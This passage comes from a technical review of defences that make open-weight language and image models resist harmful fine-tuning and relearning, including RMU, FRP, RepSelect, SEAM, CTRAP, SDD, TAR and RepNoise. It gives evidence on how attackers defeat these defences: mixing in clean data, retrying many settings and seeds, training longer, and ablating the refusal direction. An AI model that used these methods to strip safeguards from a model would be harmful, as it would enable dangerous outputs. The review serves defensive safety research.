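RMU had the lowest ES before the attack and the highest after training on both kinds of data. Most of this recovery must have come from knowledge that was still in the weights, because ES rose only from 0.064 to 0.082 in the model that had not been trained on the harmful data before the attack. Testing RMU with clean data alone would have understated the recovery, since that raised its ES to just 0.123.

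The harmful data make up at most a tenth of the combined set, so the combined attack is only slightly longer than the clean one. The large difference between them must come from the harmful examples. Training on the harmful examples alone had less effect, probably because it involved far fewer updates.

The table is also evidence against the distance hypothesis. NPO and RMU moved the weights equally far, but ES rose by 0.20 for NPO and 0.70 for RMU. Selective pruning, an older method that deletes units more active on harmful data, moved the weights much farther than either, yet the pruned model relearned more than the NPO model.

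The prediction about clean fine-tuning holds only approximately. Chen and colleagues note that nearly every weight serves both kinds of data to some extent, and that their argument covers only small changes to the model. Clean training can also alter earlier layers in ways that activate the supposedly untouched inputs. The optimiser matters too. The attacks used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a weight with a small but steady gradient can move almost as fast as one with a large gradient.

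### Deleting the weights that matter most

FRP, or forget-retain pruning, turns the same idea into an unlearning method. It gives each weight a score based on its rank within its row:

$$S_{ij}=\mathrm{rank}(F_{ij})-\beta\,\mathrm{rank}(R_{ij})+\lambda\,\mathrm{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

The constant $\beta$ protects weights that matter for clean data, and $\lambda$ favours large weights, whose removal has more effect. FRP then sets to zero the highest-scoring 3 per cent of weights in the model's MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately, and does no further training.

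Models unlearned with FRP relearned less under the combined attack than those unlearned with any other method, but their utility before the attack was only 0.499, against 0.658 for the model trained without the harmful data. A gentler setting raised utility to 0.555, but ES also rose to 0.195. Some of FRP's resistance could therefore come from damage to the model. To check this, Chen and colleagues compared FRP with RMU models of about the same utility, and ES still rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much for RMU as for FRP.

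They also compared FRP with selective pruning at almost the same weight distance. ES rose by 0.049 with FRP and by 0.144 with selective pruning, which supports their claim that the choice of weights matters. However, the FRP model had much lower utility (0.366 against 0.499), so the two models were not equally damaged.

Distance may still explain part of FRP's success. By a rough calculation, the weights it deletes from the one-billion-weight model have a typical size of about 0.02. The attack makes a few hundred updates at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and each AdamW update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. No weight can therefore move by more than a few thousandths, so the attack can't put the deleted weights back and has to restore the knowledge through other weights. With ten passes through the data instead of one, ES reached 0.752 on that model, compared with 0.365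 for the model never trained on the harmful data.

On hazardous computer security knowledge, FRP lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model from 58.3 to 42.9 per cent, and fine-tuning on clean data didn't raise it. The model still answered far more of these questions correctly than it would have by guessing, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 78.8 to 66.8 per cent, a large loss for such incomplete unlearning. The experiment didn't include an attack with harmful data, against which FRP should be weakest according to the theory.

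### Minor components of representations

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* divides the network by directions in its representations instead of by individual weights. A model's internal vectors for many harmful texts vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and sorts them by variance. The paper calls the few with the most variance dominant components and the rest minor components.

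Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components of an eight-billion-weight Llama model, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Changes to minor components lasted better. Under a simplified linear model of training, the share of a change that relearning reverses after $T$ steps is about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $c$ is a constant. If $cT$ is 3, relearning reverses 95 per cent of a change along a direction with variance 1, but only 3 per cent along one with variance 0.01. By this formula, the attacker could reach 95 per cent there too with a hundred times as many steps. The paper argues that even this might fail, because minor components encode details specific to individual texts, and their gradients cancel out when an attacker trains on many texts at once.

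Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant part of each harmful representation before calculating the unlearning loss, which directs the loss towards what is left:

$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average harmful representation, and the other $v_k$ are the top principal components. MCU isn't a complete method, so the experimenters added it to existing ones. They retrained each model for 100 passes in the partial relearning test described earlier and recorded its highest accuracy on the held-out facts. For computer security, where the original model scored 57.6 per cent, the results included:

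| Method | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 65.3 |

MLP Breaking pushes the MLP layers' outputs towards being at right angles to the original outputs. CIR, an earlier method, removes common directions from the gradient at each update. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) trains the model to stay unlearned when its weights change slightly.

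MCU had little effect by itself, and most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU to CIR helped further. Even when the models started from nearly the same accuracy, the one with MCU reached 32.6 per cent after the attack, compared with 38.9 per cent without it. SAM did better than MCU here, but not on biology. These differences are somewhat uncertain because the tests had only about 40 questions on computer security and 29 on biology.

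A control experiment supports the theory better than the main results do. The experimenters varied only which 32 directions they removed. After the attack, accuracy was 31.6 per cent when they removed dominant directions, 36.9 per cent for directions from the middle of the ranking, and 37.6 per cent for random ones. The benefit therefore depends on avoiding the dominant directions in particular.

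The experimenters also tested an attacker who has a copy of the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal activations on 80 per cent of the harmful facts. On the remaining computer security questions, the score of a model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 25.2 to 58.6 per cent, a complete recovery. With MLP Breaking and CIR, the score rose from 19.1 to 35.8 per cent. Adding MCU limited the rise to 2.9 points, from 25.8 to 28.7 per cent.

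Someone who has the original model doesn't need this attack, because that model already contains the harmful knowledge. The test still helps show what unlearning did to the network. The internal machinery was easy to rebuild after gradient ascent, whereas after MCU, matching activations on some facts did little to restore the others.

### RepSelect

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) reaches a similar diagnosis and also examines where an attack changes the weights. The researchers simulated harmful fine-tuning on an eight-billion-weight Llama model and measured how much of the weight change, among the directions they analysed, fell in the 50 directions along which harmful text varies most. The share was 34 per cent for the attack and 33 to 41 per cent for four older unlearning methods, but about 6 per cent for their own method, RepSelect. The high-variance directions also carry much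 of the variation in clean text. Some correspond to common words such as "the" or to broad subjects such as viruses, while low-variance directions respond to narrow details, such as a particular virus strain. Changing the high-variance directions therefore harms the model's performance on clean text and is easy for an attacker to undo.

RepSelect first trains a temporary adapter on the harmful data for one pass, to bring out any harmful tendency that is normally hidden. It then adds up the gradients for all the harmful examples and finds the strongest directions in the resulting matrix. It shrinks up to 512 of these directions in proportion to their strength, applies a single update to the weights and discards the adapter.

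The evaluation covered three models and five kinds of harmful data. Each method had to stop unlearning before it changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by more than a small fixed amount. An attacker then fine-tuned the model for ten passes on harmful examples similar but not identical to the test examples. In all 15 combinations of model and data, RepSelect reduced the probability of harmful answers after the attack 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods did.

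These ratios are large partly because the older methods achieved so little. On hazardous biology, the Llama model gave the correct harmful answer a per-token probability after the attack of 16.8 per cent with no unlearning, 14.8 per cent with NPO and 3.8 per cent with RepSelect. On answers that encourage cruelty to animals, the older methods matched RepSelect before the attack, but fine-tuning then completely undid their unlearning.

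RepSelect did not do well on animal cruelty either. Fine-tuning raised the probability of harmful answers from 12.8 to 17.8 per cent, above the original model's 15.6 per cent without any attack. Sondej and colleagues describe this as a 13 per cent reduction compared with the original model after the same attack, and point out that such reductions multiply over the tokens of an answer, so a 50-token answer would be about a thousandth as likely as from the attacked original. But this is the probability of one exact wording, and an attacker would accept many other wordings of the same harmful answer.

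The biology results also confirm that clean data make a weaker attack than harmful data. Fine-tuning on biology web pages raised RepSelect's figure from 2.0 per cent to only 2.1, while harmful fine-tuning raised it to 3.8. An attacker who knew how RepSelect works and trained only in low-variance directions reached 2.7 per cent at most. The defender made its changes in those directions, but they also contain less that the attacker's training can use.

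A theorem in the paper gives the share of an attack that can interfere with the defender's changes. If the strengths of the gradient's directions are $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ and the defender avoids the top $k$, that share is

$$\frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

With strengths of 10, 3 and 1 and $k=2$, it is $1/110$, or about 0.9 per cent. The theorem assumes that the attacker's total update is proportional to the defender's gradient, and that RepSelect removes the top directions completely instead of shrinking them. The theorem doesn't limit how much harmful behaviour an attacker can recover, because the attacker can leave the defender's changes in place and teach the behaviour again through the top directions.

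### Where should the change go?

All three papers recommend changing parts of the network that clean data hardly use, but they differ on harmful data. FRAG favours weights whose inputs are much more active on harmful than on clean text. Changes to those weights should survive a benign user's fine-tuning but are vulnerable to an attacker's, which produces large gradients there. MCU and RepSelect favour directions along which harmful text varies little, so fine-tuning on harmful text also has little effect on them. The tests don't settle which approach is better. Chen and colleagues relied mainly on TOFU, which Sondej and colleagues avoided because models relearn artificially added facts less readily than facts from pretraining.

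A linear example suggests why distance sometimes appears to protect a model. If a weight's input has size $a$, changing the harmful output by 1 requires changing the weight by $1/a$, and each step of an attacker's gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ undoes a fraction of about $\eta a^2$ of the remaining change. At $\eta=0.1$ and $a=1$, the weight moves by 1 and the attacker undoes half of that in seven steps. At $a=0.1$, the weight has to move by 10, and undoing half takes about 700 steps. The smaller input causes both the greater distance and the slower relearning.

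The same example shows that these methods can stop an attacker from recovering one harmful text by training on another. Suppose two harmful texts have inputs of $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(1,\,-0.1)$, and the defender adds 10 to the second weight. This raises the first output by 1 and lowers the second by 1. An attacker who trains on the first text corrects it mainly through the first weight, which lowers both outputs and roughly doubles the error on the second text. If the defender had added 1 to the first weight instead, both outputs would have risen together, and training on either text would have fixed both.

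This would explain why RepSelect held up better on biology than on animal cruelty. Biology consists of many separate facts, and the tests covered only facts the attacker didn't have. An attacker who has the facts can teach them to the model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of several well-known unlearning methods prevented relearning on hazardous biology once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. By contrast, a general willingness to describe cruelty can return through the directions that all such answers share. Producing nudity is probably more like that willingness than like a list of facts.

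Latent separation seems to make the kind of change that is easiest to reverse, because its contrastive loss shifts every harmful image in the same way. Sondej and colleagues found that in language models, the difference between the average harmful and average clean representations lies mostly along high-variance directions, which match it at least twenty times as closely as low-variance directions do. Nobody has measured this in an image generator's latents. If they behave similarly, pushing the two averages apart changes the latents mostly along the directions where an attacker's training works fastest.

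## Can harmful fine-tuning be made to damage the whole model?

Most of the defences described so far try to keep harmful abilities from coming back. Self-destruction instead lets the attacker train the model, but makes that training ruin the general abilities that make the model useful. Pan and colleagues hoped for a mild version of this, predicting that harmful fine-tuning would spoil clean images. Separation is a poor way to achieve it because it weakens the link between harmful and clean data, while self-destruction needs a strong link, so that learning from harmful data damages performance on clean data. Some language models with this defence produce gibberish when an attacker trains them on harmful data alone, but this happens much less reliably when the attacker mixes in clean data.

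### Opposed gradients

Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the harmful loss and $g_c$ that of the clean loss. The attacker takes a small step of size $s$ against the harmful gradient, which changes the weights by $-s\,g_h$. The two losses then change by about

$$\Delta L_h \approx -s\,\lVert g_h\rVert^2,\qquad \Delta L_c \approx -s\,g_h\cdot g_c$$

If the gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the attacker's step improves clean performance as well. If they point in opposing directions, it is negative and the clean loss rises. With $s=0.1$, a harmful gradient of length 2 and a clean gradient of length 1, the changes are:

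| Cosine between the gradients | Change in harmful loss | Change in clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The middle row is what perfect separation would achieve, and there the attacker's progress costs nothing.

Slowing the attacker down makes the damage worse. If the defender halves the harmful gradient to a length of 1 and keeps the cosine at −0.5, each step lowers the harmful loss by 0.1 and raises the clean loss by 0.05. The attacker then needs four steps to lower the harmful loss by 0.4, which raises the clean loss by 0.2 instead of 0.1.

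An attacker can respond by training on clean data at the same time. In the last row of the table, adding the clean gradient to the harmful one leaves the clean loss unchanged, and the harmful loss still falls by 0.3. In general, an attacker who cancels the conflict in this way keeps a share of

$$1-\cos^2\varphi$$

of the harmful progress, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. That is 75 per cent at a cosine of −0.5 and 19 per cent at −0.9. Only exactly opposed gradients would stop the attack completely.

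These formulas describe one small step from the released weights. A well-trained model is usually near a minimum of the clean loss, where the clean gradient is small, so even exactly opposed gradients may do little damage at first. The gradients also change during training, and they can't stay opposed all the way to a model that gives good harmful answers, because that model must still write fluently. The defence must therefore make training fail before it produces such a model. Damage to other abilities won't stop an attacker who keeps an untouched copy of the model for other tasks.

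### The first self-destructing models

The term "self-destructing" comes from *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), where it meant something less drastic than damaging the whole model. They wanted a model that stays useful for desired tasks but takes so much data or computation to adapt to a harmful one that an attacker would rather start from scratch. Their training method simulates the attacker's adaptation and adjusts the starting weights to hinder it. In a small experiment, it largely prevented a language model from learning to identify people's gender but left it able to classify their professions. A simpler loss without the simulation did not make the harmful task much harder to learn.

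This definition does not require the rest of the model to break. Later researchers added that requirement, partly because a stronger attack still works on a model that is merely slow to learn a harmful task.

### Related concepts in image generators

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* adds a self-destruction term to existing unlearning methods for Stable Diffusion. During training, it simulates one or more steps of harmful fine-tuning, which take the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and minimises

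$$-L_h(\theta')-\zeta\,\big[L_c(\theta')-L_c(\theta)\big]$$

where $\zeta$ sets how much the damage to clean data counts. For a single simulated step of size $\tau$, this is approximately

$$-L_h(\theta)+\tau\,\lVert g_h\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,g_h\cdot g_c$$

Minimising the first term makes the released model worse at generating harmful images, the second shrinks the harmful gradient, and the third pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions. Harmful fine-tuning is then meant to make the model forget harmless concepts closely related to the harmful one, such as "skin" and "woman" for nudity. Losing these concepts should make nudity harder to relearn.

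The researchers applied this to several unlearning methods and then fine-tuned the models on either nude or harmless images. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found nudity, first without the extra term and then with it. For the original model, the figure was 97.2%.

| Unlearning method | Before fine-tuning | 50 harmful steps | 300 harmful steps | 300 harmless steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
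| ESD (without cross-attention layers) | 6.3 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 8.5 | 34.5 / 26.1 | 14.8 / 4.2 |
| ESD (all weights) | 6.3 / 0.0 | 32.4 / 2.1 | 55.6 / 33.1 | 14.8 / 5.6 |
| UCE | 16.9 / 1.4 | 36.6 / 24.7 | 36.6 / 25.4 | 26.8 / 4.2 |
| RECE | 4.9 / 4.2 | 16.2 / 7.0 | 22.5 / 13.4 | 7.8 / 5.6 |

Meta-unlearning lowered every score, but some of the advantage existed before the attack. In the first row, the nudity score rose by 28 points without the extra term and by 26 with it. For UCE, it rose by 20 points without the term and by 24 with it. The benefit is clearest for the version of ESD that changes all the weights, but it shrinks there too as the attack continues.

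The evidence that models self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning is weak. During unlearning, the dot product of the harmful and clean gradients tended to fall, but it fluctuated a lot, and the experimenters trained and measured only one layer. They also asked a model for pictures of a "woman" during the first twelve steps of harmful fine-tuning. After one step, the picture had no human features. The model then gradually relearned to draw women, though the quality stayed fairly low. This recovery is unsurprising, because the attack data were pictures of naked women, which can reteach any concept close enough to nudity to be worth destroying.

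Simulating more steps made the defence weaker. The nudity score after an attack was 26.8 with one simulated step and 32.4 with five, although the model's clean images were better before the attack.

After 100 steps on harmless images, the model still drew normal pictures, so fine-tuning alone doesn't cause the collapse. But those images showed dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees. The test doesn't show what would happen if a user fine-tuned the model on portraits, which contain a concept the defence is meant to destroy.

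### Turning the gradients against each other

SEAM opposes the two gradients directly. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train a language model to minimise

$$L_{\text{ascent}}+\alpha L_{\text{refusal}}+\beta\cos(g_h,g_c)$$

The first term is a form of gradient ascent on harmful answers. It raises the loss on those answers, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and does more damage to the model in the process. The second term teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The last term is smallest when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

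Minimising the cosine requires knowing how each gradient changes with the weights. An exact calculation would involve a table with a row and a column for every weight in the model. Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing the gradient at the current weights and again a tiny distance $\epsilon$ away in the relevant direction $v$:

$$A\,v\approx\frac{g(\theta+\epsilon v)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

where $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a single weight with the loss $\theta^3/3$, the gradient is $\theta^2$. At $\theta=1$ the true rate of change is 2, and the estimate with $\epsilon=0.001$ is 2.001. They prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$, although extremely small values cause rounding problems.

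In the main test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers, and the ability score is the average of four multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing gives about 25 per cent. The figures are averages over 20 runs:

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, untreated | Ability, untreated | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
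|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

After fine-tuning at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the SEAM model still refused harmful requests in fluent English, but at $1\times10^{-4}$ it produced strings of "the", "to" and punctuation. The attacker couldn't avoid this collapse by training for longer at a lower rate. At $10^{-6}$, the model had an ability score of 39.2 and a harmfulness score of 9.9 after 12,500 steps, and it had collapsed by 50,000 steps.

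The opposed gradients seem to cause the collapse. When Wang and colleagues reduced $\beta$ from its usual 0.01 to 0.0001, the attack at $5\times10^{-5}$ still failed, with a harmfulness of 3.3, but the attack at $1\times10^{-4}$ succeeded, with a harmfulness of 67.5 and an ability of 47.3. So ascent and refusal training can explain the resistance to milder attacks, but the model needs the opposed gradients to withstand stronger ones.

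Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability is above 30. No attack in their main test compromised a model, but three attacks in other tests did. A Llama 3 model with three billion weights reached a harmfulness of 17.5 with an ability of 40.4, and one with eight billion weights reached 12.6 with an ability of 35.5. The Llama 2 model reached 11.7 with an ability of 49.7 when the attacker used kinds of harm that the defender had left out. These failures are slight, since the untreated Llama 3 models scored about 78 for harmfulness under the same attacks. But they suggest that an attacker who tries enough settings may find some that make the model harmful without destroying its ability.

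Mixing harmful examples into clean ones removed the collapse, as the gradient calculation predicts. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the SEAM model's ability stayed at 50.8, almost the same as before the attack. Its harmfulness was 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the untreated model. SEAM therefore held up well in this test, but self-destruction can't be the reason, because the model kept its ability. Its harmfulness was also higher than the 4.0 measured with no harmful examples, and a fifth was the largest share tested.

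In a related attack, Wang and colleagues added a clean-data loss to the harmful one. Raising the weight of this loss from 0 to 0.2 increased SEAM's harmfulness from 3.1 to 9.4 and its ability from 42.7 to 44.6. They didn't test higher weights, although an attacker who wants to keep the model intact has good reason to use them. Another attack tried to undo the opposition by rewarding a higher cosine, but the model still collapsed at higher learning rates.

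Repairing a model after the collapse proved much harder than avoiding it. Wang and colleagues took a collapsed model with an ability score of 24.5 and trained it for 50 passes through 10,000 examples, which were clean, harmful or an even mixture. The best resulting score was 25.8. Even the harmful examples failed, although their answers are also fluent English and might have been expected to restore the model's language. However, the experiment used only one learning rate. An attacker would also have little reason to repair a collapsed model, since they could download the released one again.

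SEAM offers no protection if the attacker doesn't train on harmful data. One such attack finds a direction in the model's internal activations that accompanies refusals, and edits the weights so that they can no longer produce it. It succeeded 99 per cent of the time on the untreated model and 98 per cent on the SEAM model, which evidently still contained the harmful knowledge. Extra training on longer, more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36 per cent.

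Accidental collapse seems unlikely with SEAM. After fine-tuning on four ordinary tasks, the SEAM model's scores were between 1.5 points lower and 3.3 points higher than the untreated model's. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned it on 2,000 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, a better test because these resemble harmful requests. Its ability score rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and it refused fewer safe requests than before. However, this test used low-rank adaptation, which had damaged SEAM models less than full fine-tuning in the harmful attacks.

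### A trap one step away

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, specify what the model should collapse into. Their collapse loss is low when the model gives a high probability to one fixed word, "error", whatever the text so far:

$$L_{\text{collapse}}=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(\text{error}\mid\text{text before token }t)$$

If the model gives "error" a probability of one in a million at every position, the loss is 13.8. At 99 per cent it is 0.01. The defender doesn't want the released model to behave like this, only the model that the attacker's training would produce. CTRAP therefore takes one simulated harmful step of size $\alpha$ and minimises

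$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{collapse}}(\theta-\alpha\,g_h)$$

The first term preserves helpful answers and refusals at the released weights. The second puts a broken model one harmful step away.

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for companies that fine-tune their own models on data their customers upload. The company sets the learning rate and the number of steps, so the attacker controls only the data. Such an attacker is much weaker than one who has the weights.

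On Gemma2-9B, a model with nine billion weights, they trained for 20 passes through 100 to 500 harmful examples. The share of exchanges that a classifier judged harmful was:

| Harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | NPO | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 43.8 | 33.9 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 11.3 |

NPO delayed the attack but then lost almost all its advantage. CTRAP did far better, though its score was also rising by the end. One sample answer from an attacked model began with a few ordinary words and then repeated "error" hundreds of times.

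Yi and colleagues also plot the collapse loss during fine-tuning and report that it rises sharply under harmful training. By their formula, it should fall as the model collapses. The sample answer shows the intended behaviour, so the plot may be mislabelled, but the curves can't be used to judge how complete the collapse was.

CTRAP also resisted fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and clean examples. When a quarter of the examples were harmful, its score on Gemma was 3.3, against 28.4 for ordinary safety training. The clean examples were film reviews that the model had to label "positive" or "negative". One-word answers do little to preserve a model's ability to write, so a mixture with ordinary conversations would be a harder test. CTRAP showed no visible advantage on Llama-2-7B, where its average score over all the mixtures was 3.6, against 3.1 for Booster, a method that strengthens refusals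 without causing collapse.

The size of the simulated step, $\alpha$, matters a good deal. With 100 harmful examples, the harmful score was 2.2 at $\alpha=0.1$, but 12.2 at 0.01 and 10.5 at 1. Yi and colleagues suggest that steps of the wrong size simulate the attack badly. A company can choose $\alpha$ to suit its own fine-tuning settings, but a developer who releases the weights can't, because the attacker chooses the settings afterwards.

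Users who fine-tuned on harmless data lost little accuracy. Across three models, average accuracy after fine-tuning was 0.7 points higher on film reviews than with ordinary safety training, 0.7 points lower on news classification and the same on school mathematics. In mathematics, however, accuracy fell by three points on Qwen2-7B and rose by about three on Gemma. None of these tasks resembles harmful data, so they are an easy test of whether harmless fine-tuning could trigger the damage.

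### Fluent answers to the wrong questions

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) pair about 8,000 harmful requests with well-written answers to unrelated questions, so that a request for help with a crime might get instructions for making coffee. A separate model checks that each answer is unrelated to its request. They then train the model on these pairs with ordinary fine-tuning, which needs neither a simulated attack nor second derivatives. Like latent separation, SDD attaches displaced targets to harmful prompts, but its targets are examples of the ability that the attack should destroy.

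SDD relies on harmful fine-tuning making the model's previous answers less likely. If those answers are good, fluent text, the attack has to push the model away from such text, which should reduce its general ability. But the attack lowers the probability of the coffee instructions only after a harmful request. A model could learn to stop giving them there and still explain how to make coffee to anyone who asks. Damage to the rest of the model depends on how much its internal processing of the two situations overlaps, which SDD doesn't control.

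The paper's theory doesn't fill this gap. It represents a model as a collection of reliable and unreliable features and shows that harmful fine-tuning lowers general accuracy for some combinations of them. The theorem doesn't involve the unrelated answers, so it would also apply to a model without the defence. The last inequality in the proof can't hold, because its left side contains everything on the right plus further positive terms. But other values satisfy the intended inequality, so the theorem still holds.

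The experiments are more encouraging. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples and measured the share of answers that received the worst possible harmfulness score. For the untreated model, the share rose from 0.3 per cent to 50.0, 80.3 and 80.0 per cent. For the SDD model, it was zero throughout. Chen and colleagues point out that some of the SDD model's answers may still have been harmful, because the measure leaves out answers with the second-worst score. On the version of Llama 2 without chat training, SDD's share was 15.1 per cent before the attack and between 15.1 and 21.2 per cent after it.

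Harmful fine-tuning reduced the SDD chat model's general ability, as intended. Its MMLU score fell from 47.0 to 29.3, not far above guessing, and its score on elementary science questions fell from 33.0 to 13.8. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations instead raised the scores to 49.1 and 35.0. Chen and colleagues don't give the untreated model's scores after the same harmful fine-tuning, so the table isn't enough to tell how much of the damage SDD caused. The untreated chat model lost only about two points of ability in the SEAM tests, which suggests that SDD caused most of it, though those attacks used different data and settings.

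These attacks on SDD used only harmful data. An attacker who added ordinary questions with good answers would train the model to keep the ability that the defence relies on destroying. The attacker could easily find such questions and answers, because the unrelated answers in SDD's own training set came from public collections of them.

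## What happens when the attacker keeps training?

Most of the attacks described so far stopped after a fixed number of steps. Someone who has the weights can keep training, or start again with other settings. When researchers continued the attacks on language models, most defences delayed harmful fine-tuning but didn't prevent it. None of these experiments tested latent separation, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

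### Why a short test says little

Suppose each step of harmful fine-tuning covers 10 per cent of the remaining distance to the attacker's goal, and a defence cuts this to 1 per cent. After 20 steps, the attacker has covered 88 per cent of the distance without the defence and 18 per cent with it, so the defence looks very effective. After 200 steps, the attacker has covered 87 per cent even with the defence. Pan and colleagues used 20 steps in their standard attack on latent separation and 200 in their longest.

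Making an attack ten times slower helps the defender if the attack already needs a lot of compute, but few attacks in this field do. Even the 10,000-step attack by O'Brien and colleagues would have taken only about a week if slowed that much.

Researchers who study adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a classifier, faced this problem earlier. Zloczower and colleagues repeat the advice from that work, which is to plot the attack's success against the number of iterations and check that doubling the number no longer helps. Few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. A defender can train for longer too, but has to stop before release, and the attacker can then decide how long to train.

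### The same attack, run again

Even an attack of the same length can give a different result when repeated. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined RepNoise, which makes harmful representations resemble noise, and TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, describes it as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks considered in that paper.

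Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise using the released model and the original code, data and settings. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples, and they ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The published scores fell within the range of their results. But at the two higher of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five attacked models was almost as harmful as one with no defence.

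An attacker can keep the best of several attempts, so the defender's worst result matters more than the average. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A defence that stops 80 per cent of attempts has a 67 per cent chance of failing at least once in five.

Rosati and colleagues had already noticed this sensitivity. In an appendix, they report that RepNoise withstood three passes through the harmful data with one random seed, but failed after one pass with another seed at the same learning rate. For this reason, they left averages over seeds out of their main results.

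TAR did no better. The released model, which was meant to have lost its knowledge of biological threats, scored about 25 per cent on four-option questions, the same as guessing. In the original tests, two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45 per cent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60 per cent, close to the model's score before TAR. Their attacks lasted 1,000 steps, although the original paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000. That claim rested on tests with 28 simulated attackers. In the biology tests, 20 of the 28 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings, so a good average across them is weak evidence of resistance to other kinds of attack.

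Much of the knowledge was probably still in the models. An early TAR model scored above 45 per cent without any further training when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the usual chat format and graded its full answers. A later version no longer did this, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) likewise found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that safeguarded models can fail without any fine-tuning. Training on harmless data also restored the missing abilities in both TAR and RepNoise models, and 100 examples were enough for RepNoise.

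Qi and colleagues want defenders to state the conditions under which a defence holds, but they don't conclude that such defences are worthless. Manufacturers of household safes already state such conditions. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools.

### Four kinds of defence

Zloczower and colleagues asked a narrower question. If a defence works against the attack its designers had in mind, does it still work when the same attack goes on for longer? They began by sorting fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, by the kind of loss that each one uses:

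| Kind of loss | What the defender trains for | Defences | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | The model stays safe after any small change to its weights or activations | 6 | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Information removal | Activations for harmful text contain nothing useful to an attacker | 2 | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | The model has some chosen property after a simulated attack | 6 | Booster, TAR, CTRAP |
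| Coupling | Learning from harmful data damages clean abilities | 2 | SEAM, SDD |

The counts add up to sixteen because one defence, KT-IPA, combines information removal with look-ahead.

All of these losses describe the attacker in a limited way. A robust-region method, for instance, minimises

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones well. The defender prepares for changes $\delta$ no larger than $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 1 and each attack step moves the weights by 0.01 in roughly the same direction, the attacker leaves the prepared region after 100 steps. A look-ahead method has a similar limit in the length of the attack it simulates, which may be a single step. Information removal and coupling depend on properties of the model at release, and later training can change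 those properties.

This argument shows where the guarantee ends, but some protection may remain beyond that point. For instance, ResAlign withstood much longer fine-tuning on harmless images than its training had simulated. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how far protection extends.

### Seventy-two attacks

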